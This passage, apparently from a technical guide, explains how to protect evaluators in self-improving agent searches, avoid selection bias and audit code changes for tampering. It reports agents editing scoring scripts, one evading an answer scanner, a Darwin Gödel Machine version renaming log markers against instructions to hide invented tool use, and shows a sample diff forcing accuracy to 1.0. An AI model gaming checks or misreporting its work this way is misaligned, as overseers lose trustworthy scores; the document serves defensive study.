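The evaluator also allows no overlap between circles. If it tolerated overlaps of up to one millionth to allow for rounding errors, a program could take a packing of touching circles and add half a millionth to each radius, raising the sum of the radii by 0.000013. That could look like a new record if the best packings differ only in the fifth decimal place. With zero tolerance, a program has to shrink its circles slightly to allow for its own rounding errors.

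A task with secret answers works the same way. The worker gets 50 questions and returns 50 predictions, and only the scorer compares them with the answers.

The scorer also needs a rule for runs that fail. Yu and colleagues leave out tasks that fail because of the infrastructure, including timeouts on an overloaded processor. This is fair if the failures are unrelated to the candidate. But if ten failures were dropped from the count, a candidate that got 25 of 50 cases right would score 62.5% instead of 50%. The controller should therefore classify a failure as an infrastructure problem only on evidence from outside the worker, such as a failed image download, and rerun the case instead of dropping it.

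### Testing protected and unprotected evaluators

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured the effect of this kind of protection. Agents were given three machine-learning projects: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each attempt starts with a fresh workspace that contains a training script, a scoring script and the data. The agent proposes edits, and the system applies them, then trains and scores the model.

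The researchers looked for two kinds of cheating: changing the scoring script and reading test data during training. They compared four settings, testing each with scripted attacks and with ordinary agents told only to improve the score.

| Scoring script | Test data during training | Scripted attacks on scoring that worked | Scripted reads of test data that worked | Attempts by ordinary agents that ended in cheating |
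|---|---|---|---|---|
| workspace copy | readable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| clean copy outside | readable | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| workspace copy | blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| clean copy outside | blocked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rates were the same for both language models in the study. Each combination of model and setting had 120 scripted attempts and 240 by ordinary agents. The two defences are independent, so blocking one kind of cheating did nothing to prevent the other.

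Agents could still edit the scoring script in their workspace. The system recorded that the script's digest had changed, but it computed the score elsewhere with the clean copy, so the edit had no effect. With this setup, a designer doesn't have to find and block every way of editing the file.

The 50% figure should be read with some caution. Atinafu and Cohen count any edit to the scoring script as attempted tampering, whatever the reason, though they also found that reported scores were often well above the true ones. The study used equal numbers of two kinds of ordinary agent, so both models would also show a rate of exactly half if one kind always edited the script and the other never did. The models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, are also small and old.

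The ordinary agents never read test data during training. But the system logs file access from inside the Python process, so it can miss reads by programs that the process starts. The study also leaves out attacks on the operating system. The zeros in the last row therefore apply to a limited set of attacks.

Full protection added about 2% to the median running time in a control condition where the agent changed nothing. With ordinary agents, scoring from the clean copy added roughly 25–31%, which Atinafu and Cohen attribute to extra trusted checks and more rounds of evaluation. The overhead would be lower in the circle-packing system, because the main added step is starting another process, and comparing 325 pairs of circles takes far less time than the model call that produced the candidate.

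### Who can read and write what in Evo-Bench

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) applies similar rules to a more complicated system, in which one language model improves the scaffold that another model uses. The first model, called the evolver, acts as the proposer. It can have the scaffold scored up to 20 times on 160 validation tasks. The final result comes from a separate set of 448 tasks.

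The evolver may read the validation scores, the full records of past runs and even the expected answers, because it needs them to find out why a run failed. It may write only to the scaffold and to a scratch area called the workbench.

When the other model attempts a task, it gets an immutable snapshot of the scaffold, a fresh workspace and a version of the task without the answer or any scoring fields. It does not get the evolver's notes, the validation records or the workspaces of other runs. The scoring code, the task lists, the rule for combining scores and the evaluation count stay in a fixed program outside both sandboxes. The final test begins only after the evolver has committed to one version, and it returns nothing to the evolver.

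If the evolver has read an answer, mount rules alone can't stop it from copying that answer into the scaffold, where the snapshot would preserve it. The system scans source code and run records for copied answers. More importantly, the final test uses different tasks, so a copied validation answer would not help there.

The search tasks in *Evo-Bench* create another leak because they require web access, and some benchmark answers are online. Huang and colleagues scan retrieved content for known answer sources and score any run that retrieved one as zero. One model, MiniMax M3, tried to evade the scanner, and the researchers scored those runs as zero after a separate audit.

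The designer of a steering system can restrict the proposer more than *Evo-Bench* restricts its evolver. To improve the running example, the proposer needs to know which candidates the module chose and what they scored, but not the answers to any test.

### The Philadelphia Fed protocol

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a simpler version for researchers who let an agent search for a better statistical method. The protocol has four files: an instruction contract with the aim and the rules, an immutable evaluator that returns one score, a single editable script that contains the method, and a log of every attempt, including crashes and rejected versions. The agent edits the script, runs the evaluator and keeps the change if the score improves.

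Shin adds a final test on a holdout, which is data the agent never had. The researcher scores the chosen script on it once, after the search ends.

Shin tried the protocol on a forecasting problem. The agent had to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one. The evaluator used data up to 2016. Shin collected the data for 2017–2025 only after the searches were over, so no file in the workspace could have leaked them. The table gives each method's typical forecast error divided by that of a simple average of the forecasts, so a value below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the simple average.

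| Search | Attempts | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Run 3 looked better than Run 1 on the search data, but on the holdout it did worse than the simple average, which Run 1 still beat. The holdout covers only 36 quarters, and the gains of Runs 1 and 2 over the simple average are not statistically significant. The results are therefore stronger evidence against Run 3 than for the other two methods.

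The contract required the agent to tune one existing method without combining it with others, but Run 2 ended with a combination that ranks the forecasters and corrects their bias. The evaluator couldn't enforce an instruction written in English, but the log shows how the methods changed and when the search left its original task. Each version is also saved in version control, so a reader can rerun it and check its score.

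Shin warns that the language model may remember economic data from the holdout period even if the workspace doesn't contain them. His evaluator passes only past data to the method, and the researcher can detect edits to other files. But the evaluator runs the candidate script inside its own process, so a hostile script could still reach what the evaluator holds in memory. The protocol makes a cooperative agent's search easy to inspect. A steering system can use the same four files, but it should run the editable one in a separate worker.

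### High scores from an untouched evaluator

Isolation does not stop a search from fitting the tasks it uses for scoring. For comparison, Yu and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier method in which a coding agent rewrites its own code, and found clear examples of this. The tasks came from SecRepoBench, where an agent has to fill in missing C or C++ code so that the program works and a known attack on it fails.

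Several evolved scaffolds assumed a particular bug. One treated every task as a read past the end of a buffer in text-decoding code. Another worked through a fixed series of repairs for writes past the end of a buffer. These assumptions were right often enough on the search tasks to raise the score, and they required no access to the scoring files.

The next table shows the percentage of tasks on which the attack failed. Each column covers 30 tasks and gives the mean of three runs.

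| Scaffold | Search tasks | Held-out tasks, familiar bug types | Held-out tasks, new bug types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 56.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 76.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| *Harmony Harness* | 93.3 | 93.3 | 66.7 |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 20 points on the search tasks and nothing on either held-out set. Since it didn't improve even on familiar types of bug, its scaffolds were probably fitted to details of the 30 search tasks. On the new bug types, the share of solutions that were both working and secure fell from 36.7% to 33.3%, but the difference is one task.

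The system Yu and colleagues built did much better, although its gain also shrank, from about 37 points on the search tasks to 20 on the new bug types. They credit a step that finds hardcoded details in the scaffold and replaces them with something the agent works out at run time.

One variant of their own system failed more seriously. Its proposer could read the scorer's raw error output, and the system accepted any change that didn't reduce the number of working programs. This variant scored 100% for both function and security on the search tasks, where the starting scaffold had produced code that was both working and secure 46.7% of the time. All the protections for the scoring files were on. But when the researchers read the winning scaffold's runs, they found that its code satisfied the scorer without being secure. This is another reason to replace detailed scorer errors with a few fixed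 codes.

A steering module can also overfit to its search tasks. If candidates always had the same names, a module could contain a rule such as "after 25 trials, choose B" because B did well in earlier searches. The controller can prevent this by giving candidates new random names in every search. It is harder to prevent a module from relying on a pattern specific to one packing problem, such as new candidates rarely overtaking the leader after a certain number of trials.

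### How selection turns noise into progress

A search can also appear to make progress when no candidate is better than any other. Suppose 100 candidates each answer 50 yes-or-no questions by guessing independently, so each has a true accuracy of 50%. The average score is 25 right, with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

Any one candidate has a 0.77% chance of getting at least 34 right, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 1 − 0.9923¹⁰⁰, or about 54%. On average, the best candidate gets 33.8 right, a score of 68%. If the controller keeps the best candidate and reports its score, the search seems to have gained 18 points, but the same candidate would average 50% on new questions.

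For N candidates and n questions, the expected best score is approximately

0.5 + m(N) · 0.5/√n,

where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000.

| Candidates | Questions for each | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 50 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 77% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 54% |

Trying fewer candidates reduces the false gain only a little, and it also lowers the chance of finding a good one. Using more questions reduces the false gain further, but even 20 times as many questions only cut it from 18 points to 4.

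Scores in real searches are noisy too. In one *Evo-Bench* run, three versions of a scaffold were byte-identical, yet their validation scores differed by up to 2.2 points. The digests in the controller's log make such repeats easy to find, and comparing their scores gives an estimate of the noise without extra runs.

Huang and colleagues give both validation and final scores for three of the runs they describe in detail. After 20 evaluations, Kimi K2.7 Code went back to its best version, whose score fell from 45.9 on validation to 38.7 on the final tasks. Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted versions that were not their best, and their scores fell less, from 45.4 to 39.4 and from 42.6 to 39.1. Selecting on noise in the validation scores would produce this pattern, but three runs are too few to establish that it did, and the final tasks may have been a little harder.

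### Limited queries, fresh cases and one final test

Every exact score also reveals some information about the answers. If two sets of predictions differ on a single question, the difference between their scores shows which prediction is right. With enough scoring requests, a proposer could reconstruct the whole answer key without reading it. The controller should therefore count these requests against a fixed limit, as *Evo-Bench* does.

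The evaluator can also make each score less informative by rounding it, or by announcing a new best only when it beats the old one by a set margin. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a margin rule of this kind for competition leaderboards in 2015. Such a rule leaves small improvements unreported, whether they are real or due to chance.

Stored answers are useless if the agent gets new tasks every round. Xu gives his agent 60 new training tasks in each of the first five rounds, 12 from each of five benchmarks, and never repeats one. His system also doesn't choose its final version by highest score, which avoids favoring a version that scored well by luck. He ran the whole process three times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the average scores on held-out tasks were 60.7, 61.0 and 60.2. Each was more than 4.5 points above the starting scaffold, so the gain is unlikely to be the result of one lucky run.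 The drawback is that this method needs many tasks, 300 for five rounds.

Fresh cases don't remove the bias if the controller uses them to select again. Suppose it takes the ten best guessers from the example, gives each 50 new questions and keeps the one with the highest second score. That score will average about 61%, because it is the highest of ten. An unbiased estimate requires another set of questions that the controller never uses for selection.

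To get that estimate, the controller chooses the winner, freezes it and scores it once on a held-out test set. With 50 cases, a guesser's score would vary by about 7 points either way; with 1,000, it would vary by 1.6. If the designer dislikes the result and returns to the search, the next winner needs new test cases, because the old ones have now influenced the search.

In the circle-packing system, the steering module needs a held-out test because a single search may go well or badly depending on what the model happens to write. If the proposer tries 500 modules and keeps the one whose search ended best, that module may just have been lucky. The packing itself doesn't need a held-out test, because the scorer can check it exactly and the number of earlier attempts doesn't affect whether it is valid.

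To test whether the winning module is better than the original `choose`, the controller can run both on 20 packing problems that no earlier search used, with the same model and the same number of calls. If neither were better and there were no ties, the new module would win at least 15 of the 20 comparisons only about 2% of the time.

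## Auditing code changes for tampering

Testing the winning module on new problems shows how well it works, but not how the search arrived at it. Many systems let generated code change more than the rule for choosing candidates. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold may edit the logging code, the retry rules or the notes it passes to the next round. A designer may also ask a coding agent to improve the controller. These edits can distort the results even if the agent cannot access the scoring files. An audit checks each accepted change for such effects, including ones nobody thought to prevent.

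Wang, Zhang and Shao, whose *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* is the most detailed study of the problem, give the example of a two-line edit hidden in a larger, mostly harmless change. It replaces the overall accuracy with a fixed value of 1.0 just before the program saves it. In a simplified version, with a plus sign marking the added line, the code could look like this:

```diff
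 accuracy = correct / total
+accuracy = 1.0
 save({"accuracy": accuracy})
```

A source check would accept this line, because assigning a number to a variable is ordinary Python.

### Five roles and seven obligations

Wang, Zhang and Shao describe each case of tampering by the role of the affected code and the obligation the edit violates. The table applies their five roles to the circle-packing system.

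| Role | What the code does | Possible tampering | How an auditor could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | runs a version | give one candidate extra time | compare the recorded limits |
| Evaluation | turns outputs into scores | tolerate overlapping circles | rescore the saved packings |
| Selection | decides which versions to keep | ignore a version's failed runs | apply the rule again to the full log |
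| Recording | stores versions, results and decisions | overwrite a score | recalculate it from the saved output |
| Propagation | passes versions or notes to later iterations | hide failures from the proposer | compare the proposer's prompts with the log |

The seven obligations are:

- measurement validity: a score supports the claim made about it;
- representational fidelity: a record matches what happened;
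- procedural integrity: the code follows the prescribed procedure;
- authorization and access boundaries: actions stay within what is permitted;
- protected artifact and state integrity: protected files and data keep their required contents;
- provenance and source attribution: each result belongs to the right version, run and source;
- required-set completeness: nothing required is missing.

The accuracy example is a recording edit that violates representational fidelity. An auditor can classify it by comparing the code before and after the change, without deciding what the model intended or whether the edit helped the new version. A careless edit that drops failed runs from a log therefore also counts as tampering. This is sensible for maintenance because the log needs repair either way, but a count of tampering cases can include careless edits as well as attempts to cheat.

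### Testing auditors with planted edits

To measure how well language models audit code, Wang, Zhang and Shao needed changes with tampering in known places. They took real changes from three self-improving systems and had GPT 5.6 Sol plant one to five pairs of edits in each change. Each pair has one edit that violates an obligation and one benign edit in the same place that appears to serve the same purpose. In the accuracy example, the benign edit might round the value to four decimal places.

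Because of this pairing, an auditor can't succeed by flagging everything near a sensitive variable. A simple word-based classifier got only 56.2% of cases right, compared with 49.6% for random guessing.

The auditors saw the complete change and the earlier version of every file it touched. In the classification task, with 1,765 samples, they judged lines the researchers had picked out. In the localisation task, with 1,801 samples, they had to find the tampering themselves.

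| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Planted tampering found | Benign edits wrongly flagged | Cost of the localisation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

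The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged nearly everything. Sol may have recognised the planted edits more easily because it wrote them, but Opus, which comes from another company, did about as well. All the edits came from one model working from known examples, so the scores may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of tampering.

Luna is cheap enough to audit every iteration, but it is much worse at explaining what it finds. It named the correct role for 40.2% of the planted tampering edits, or about half of those it found.

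Other auditors have had much less testing. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, uses an auditing agent to detect cheating. Agents mostly refused direct requests to attack the benchmark, so the researchers encouraged cheating by withholding the key that the agent under construction needed for model calls. The auditor agreed with a human on all eight verdicts. That is encouraging, but an auditor that would agree only 69% of the time over many verdicts would still match all eight about 5% of the time.

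### Flags in released runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao then had Luna audit published records from five systems. Four improve agents or workflows over many iterations. The fifth, ScientistOne, does automated research and doesn't rewrite its own scaffold, but its agents edit their workspaces and shared settings.

| System | Iterations with at least one flag | Flags per iteration | Benign edits per iteration that would give the same rate |
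|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

The last column is a check on how many of these flags could be false. If an auditor wrongly flags a benign edit with probability f, and an iteration contains n independent benign edits and no tampering, the chance of at least one flag is

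1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Luna's false-positive rate per edit, f, was 0.063 on the planted edits. At that rate, the chance of at least one false flag in ten benign edits is 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48%. Fifteen benign edits would be enough to produce the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate without any tampering.

Luna also misses about a quarter of the tampering, which lowers the reported rate. The estimate of the true rate depends almost entirely on the number of benign edits per iteration, which nobody has measured. If each tampered iteration contains one tampering edit, the Darwin Gödel Machine's 63.1% would mean that about 65% of its iterations were tampered with at five benign edits per iteration, 39% at ten, and only 3% at fifteen.

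The calculation may exaggerate the problem, because the planted benign edits were meant to resemble tampering. Luna would probably flag an ordinary edit, such as a reworded prompt, less often. The researchers also inspected a sample of Luna's predictions by hand. But the real changes have no verified labels, so the flag rates are best used to decide where to look for tampering.

The same caution applies to the breakdown by role. In HyperAgents, 59% of the flags concerned evaluation, but Luna's role labels are often wrong. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also kept the official evaluation and parent selection fixed in its main runs, so an agent that edited evaluation code in its own files would not necessarily have changed its official score.

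Flagged edits can outlast the iteration that introduced them. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some flagged edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents after 80 to 100 iterations. Those agents carried an average of 5.2 flagged edits in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. False flags accumulate the same way. A line of eight changes with ten benign edits each would collect about five false flags.

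Even so, early changes need the closest attention, because every later version may inherit them. Auditing only accepted changes also makes the flags more useful. Suppose a search produces 500 steering modules, each with one edit to check, and five have been tampered with. Luna would flag about four of those five and 31 harmless edits, so only one flag in nine would be right. If the controller accepted only 20 of the modules and Luna audited just those, a person would have to check only one or two false flags.

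### A perfect score from an edited log

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a clear case of tampering. The researchers wanted to stop a coding agent from inventing tool use, for example by writing that tests had passed when it had never run them. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the model wrote those markers in its own text, a hidden checker flagged the text as an imitation of a tool call.

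Version 114 of the agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers that the checker looked for with a new log format, despite an instruction not to change them. The checker could no longer find any markers, and the model could keep inventing tool use. Version 96 scored 1.67 by reducing the problem without tampering, so choosing the highest score would have selected the version that tampered.

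A comment in the changed code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format, which sounds like routine tidying. Comments can mislead a human or model reviewer, so it makes sense to run a second audit on the code without them. Regenerating the source from Python's syntax tree removes the comments.

Hiding the checker was not enough, because the agent controlled the evidence the checker relied on. If the controller had counted tool calls as it carried them out, editing the agent's log would not have changed the count. In the circle-packing system, the controller's own count of model calls serves this purpose.

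### Records that an auditor needs

For each version of the steering module, the controller should save:

- the digest of its parent, so that an auditor can trace the version back to the start;
- the patch, meaning the exact lines added and removed, and the full source before and after;
- the digest of the resulting code;
- the environment, meaning the limits, the model and its settings, and the digests recorded at scoring;
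- the raw outputs, meaning every reply from the module and every packing from a candidate program, before any program parses them.

Missing parent links can't always be reconstructed later. The published ADAS records don't have enough information to link each version to its parent, so Wang, Zhang and Shao could not check whether the flagged ADAS edits persisted. The archive described in *Darwin Godel Machine* keeps the changes, prompts and settings for the whole line of versions, so researchers can also return to an earlier one.

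Saving raw outputs is the best protection against an overwritten result. If the log gives an accuracy of 1.0 but only 31 of the 50 saved answers are correct, the log is wrong, even if the code looks fine. The log should also include failed and rejected versions, because an auditor needs them to reapply the selection rule.

Changes to the log can be detected if each entry includes a digest that covers the previous entry. For entry rᵢ, the controller calculates hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ), where H is the digest function. Changing entry 40 of 500 would change h₄₀ and every later digest. A program that could rewrite the whole log could also recalculate the digests, so the controller should regularly copy the latest one to another machine.

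Some problems show up only in records of what an agent did. *Ouroboros* (2026), which describes a coding agent that develops its own code, reports an audit of the agent's runs on Terminal-Bench. In one rewarded attempt, the agent put the expected files on a web server without building the system supposed to deliver them. The researchers removed that attempt from the reported score.

In another benchmark, the task names revealed which public code change contained the solution, and both agents being compared found reference material. When the researchers excluded every task on which either agent had found the solution, the agents' ranking reversed.

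### Rerunning selected candidates

An auditor who reads a code change may suspect that a score is wrong, but rerunning the candidate under a clean evaluator tests the score directly. The evaluator has to come from a trusted copy, as in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, and run in a fresh environment. The auditor then doesn't need to identify the tampering method or trust the scores the search recorded.

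In the circle-packing system, the check that takes the least compute is to rescore the saved packings. The auditor can also rerun the saved module on the recorded search states and compare its outputs with those in the log. In the running example, the original state must again give B and 5. Because the module's output depends only on its input, a different output means that the code, the environment or the log has changed. Neither check needs a model call. Running the module on new problems takes more compute, but it also tests whether the improvement was real.

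*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) audited large reported gains from methods that improve an agent's prompts, skills or memory. Many of the gains depended on shortcuts in the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. When the researchers repaired the evaluations and rescored the same prompts and skills, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Adding one sentence to the original prompt had reproduced a median of 90% of the reported gains.

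*CompoundingKernel* (2026) cites a similar case in GPU programming. Under stricter tests, the measured speed of the best model's code on the KernelBench benchmark fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times that of the reference code.

A rerun can also expose lucky scores. Zeng and colleagues took every version from 16 searches on Terminal-Bench and ran it eight times per task, instead of once as in the searches. Scores had seemed to rise by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the searches, but on the rerun the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Language models that read records of the runs picked the better of two versions only 45% to 49% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They were judging quality rather than looking for tampering, but their results show that reading records is a limited way to test for improvement.

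One rerun isn't enough either. A single run also picked the better version only about half the time. For two fixed versions, the number of full evaluations that each needs is roughly

N = 2 · (2.8/Δ)² · σ²,

where Δ is the true difference between them and σ is the standard deviation of one evaluation. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 4 points, which is typical of Terminal-Bench, a difference of 3.4 points needs about 22 evaluations of each version, while a 10-point difference needs three. Rescoring a saved packing needs only one, but comparing two steering modules takes repeated runs.

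The choice of tasks also matters. In *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026), one scaffold's score rose from 0.375 to 0.725 on four validation tasks, but the gain disappeared on a larger set. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports an improvement that held up on 56 tasks kept out of the search. After three fresh runs of the old and new agents on each task, the lower confidence bound for the gain was 5.6 percentage points.

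The comparison also has to give both sides the same resources. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave each method five attempts per task and let it use the tests to pick a successful one. Repeated attempts with the original scaffold solved 82.0% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, while the best evolved scaffold, judged on one attempt per task, solved 69.7%. Much of the apparent improvement from evolving a scaffold may therefore come from having more attempts. On long games, however, the evolved scaffolds beat a fixed one with the same budget.

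It is worth rerunning several leading versions, not just the winner. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared agents in four pools, and the agent with the highest score did not have the largest average improvement in any of them.

Reruns can also reduce some suspicion of tampering. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent improved from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 coding tasks used in the search. On the full benchmark, which consists mostly of other tasks, the improvement was smaller but still large, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The flagged edits, whatever they did, do not account for most of the system's progress.

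Reading the changes is still necessary after a clean rerun. The rerun may not reveal an edit that deletes failed runs from the log or gives the agent access to a forbidden file, since neither has to affect the new score. A rerun also repeats any mistake in the evaluator. If version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine ran again with the same checker, it would probably get another perfect score.

If a version scores much lower on a rerun than it did in the log, the controller should stop building on it until someone finds the cause. The parent links identify every later version that may have inherited the fault, and those need a rerun too.
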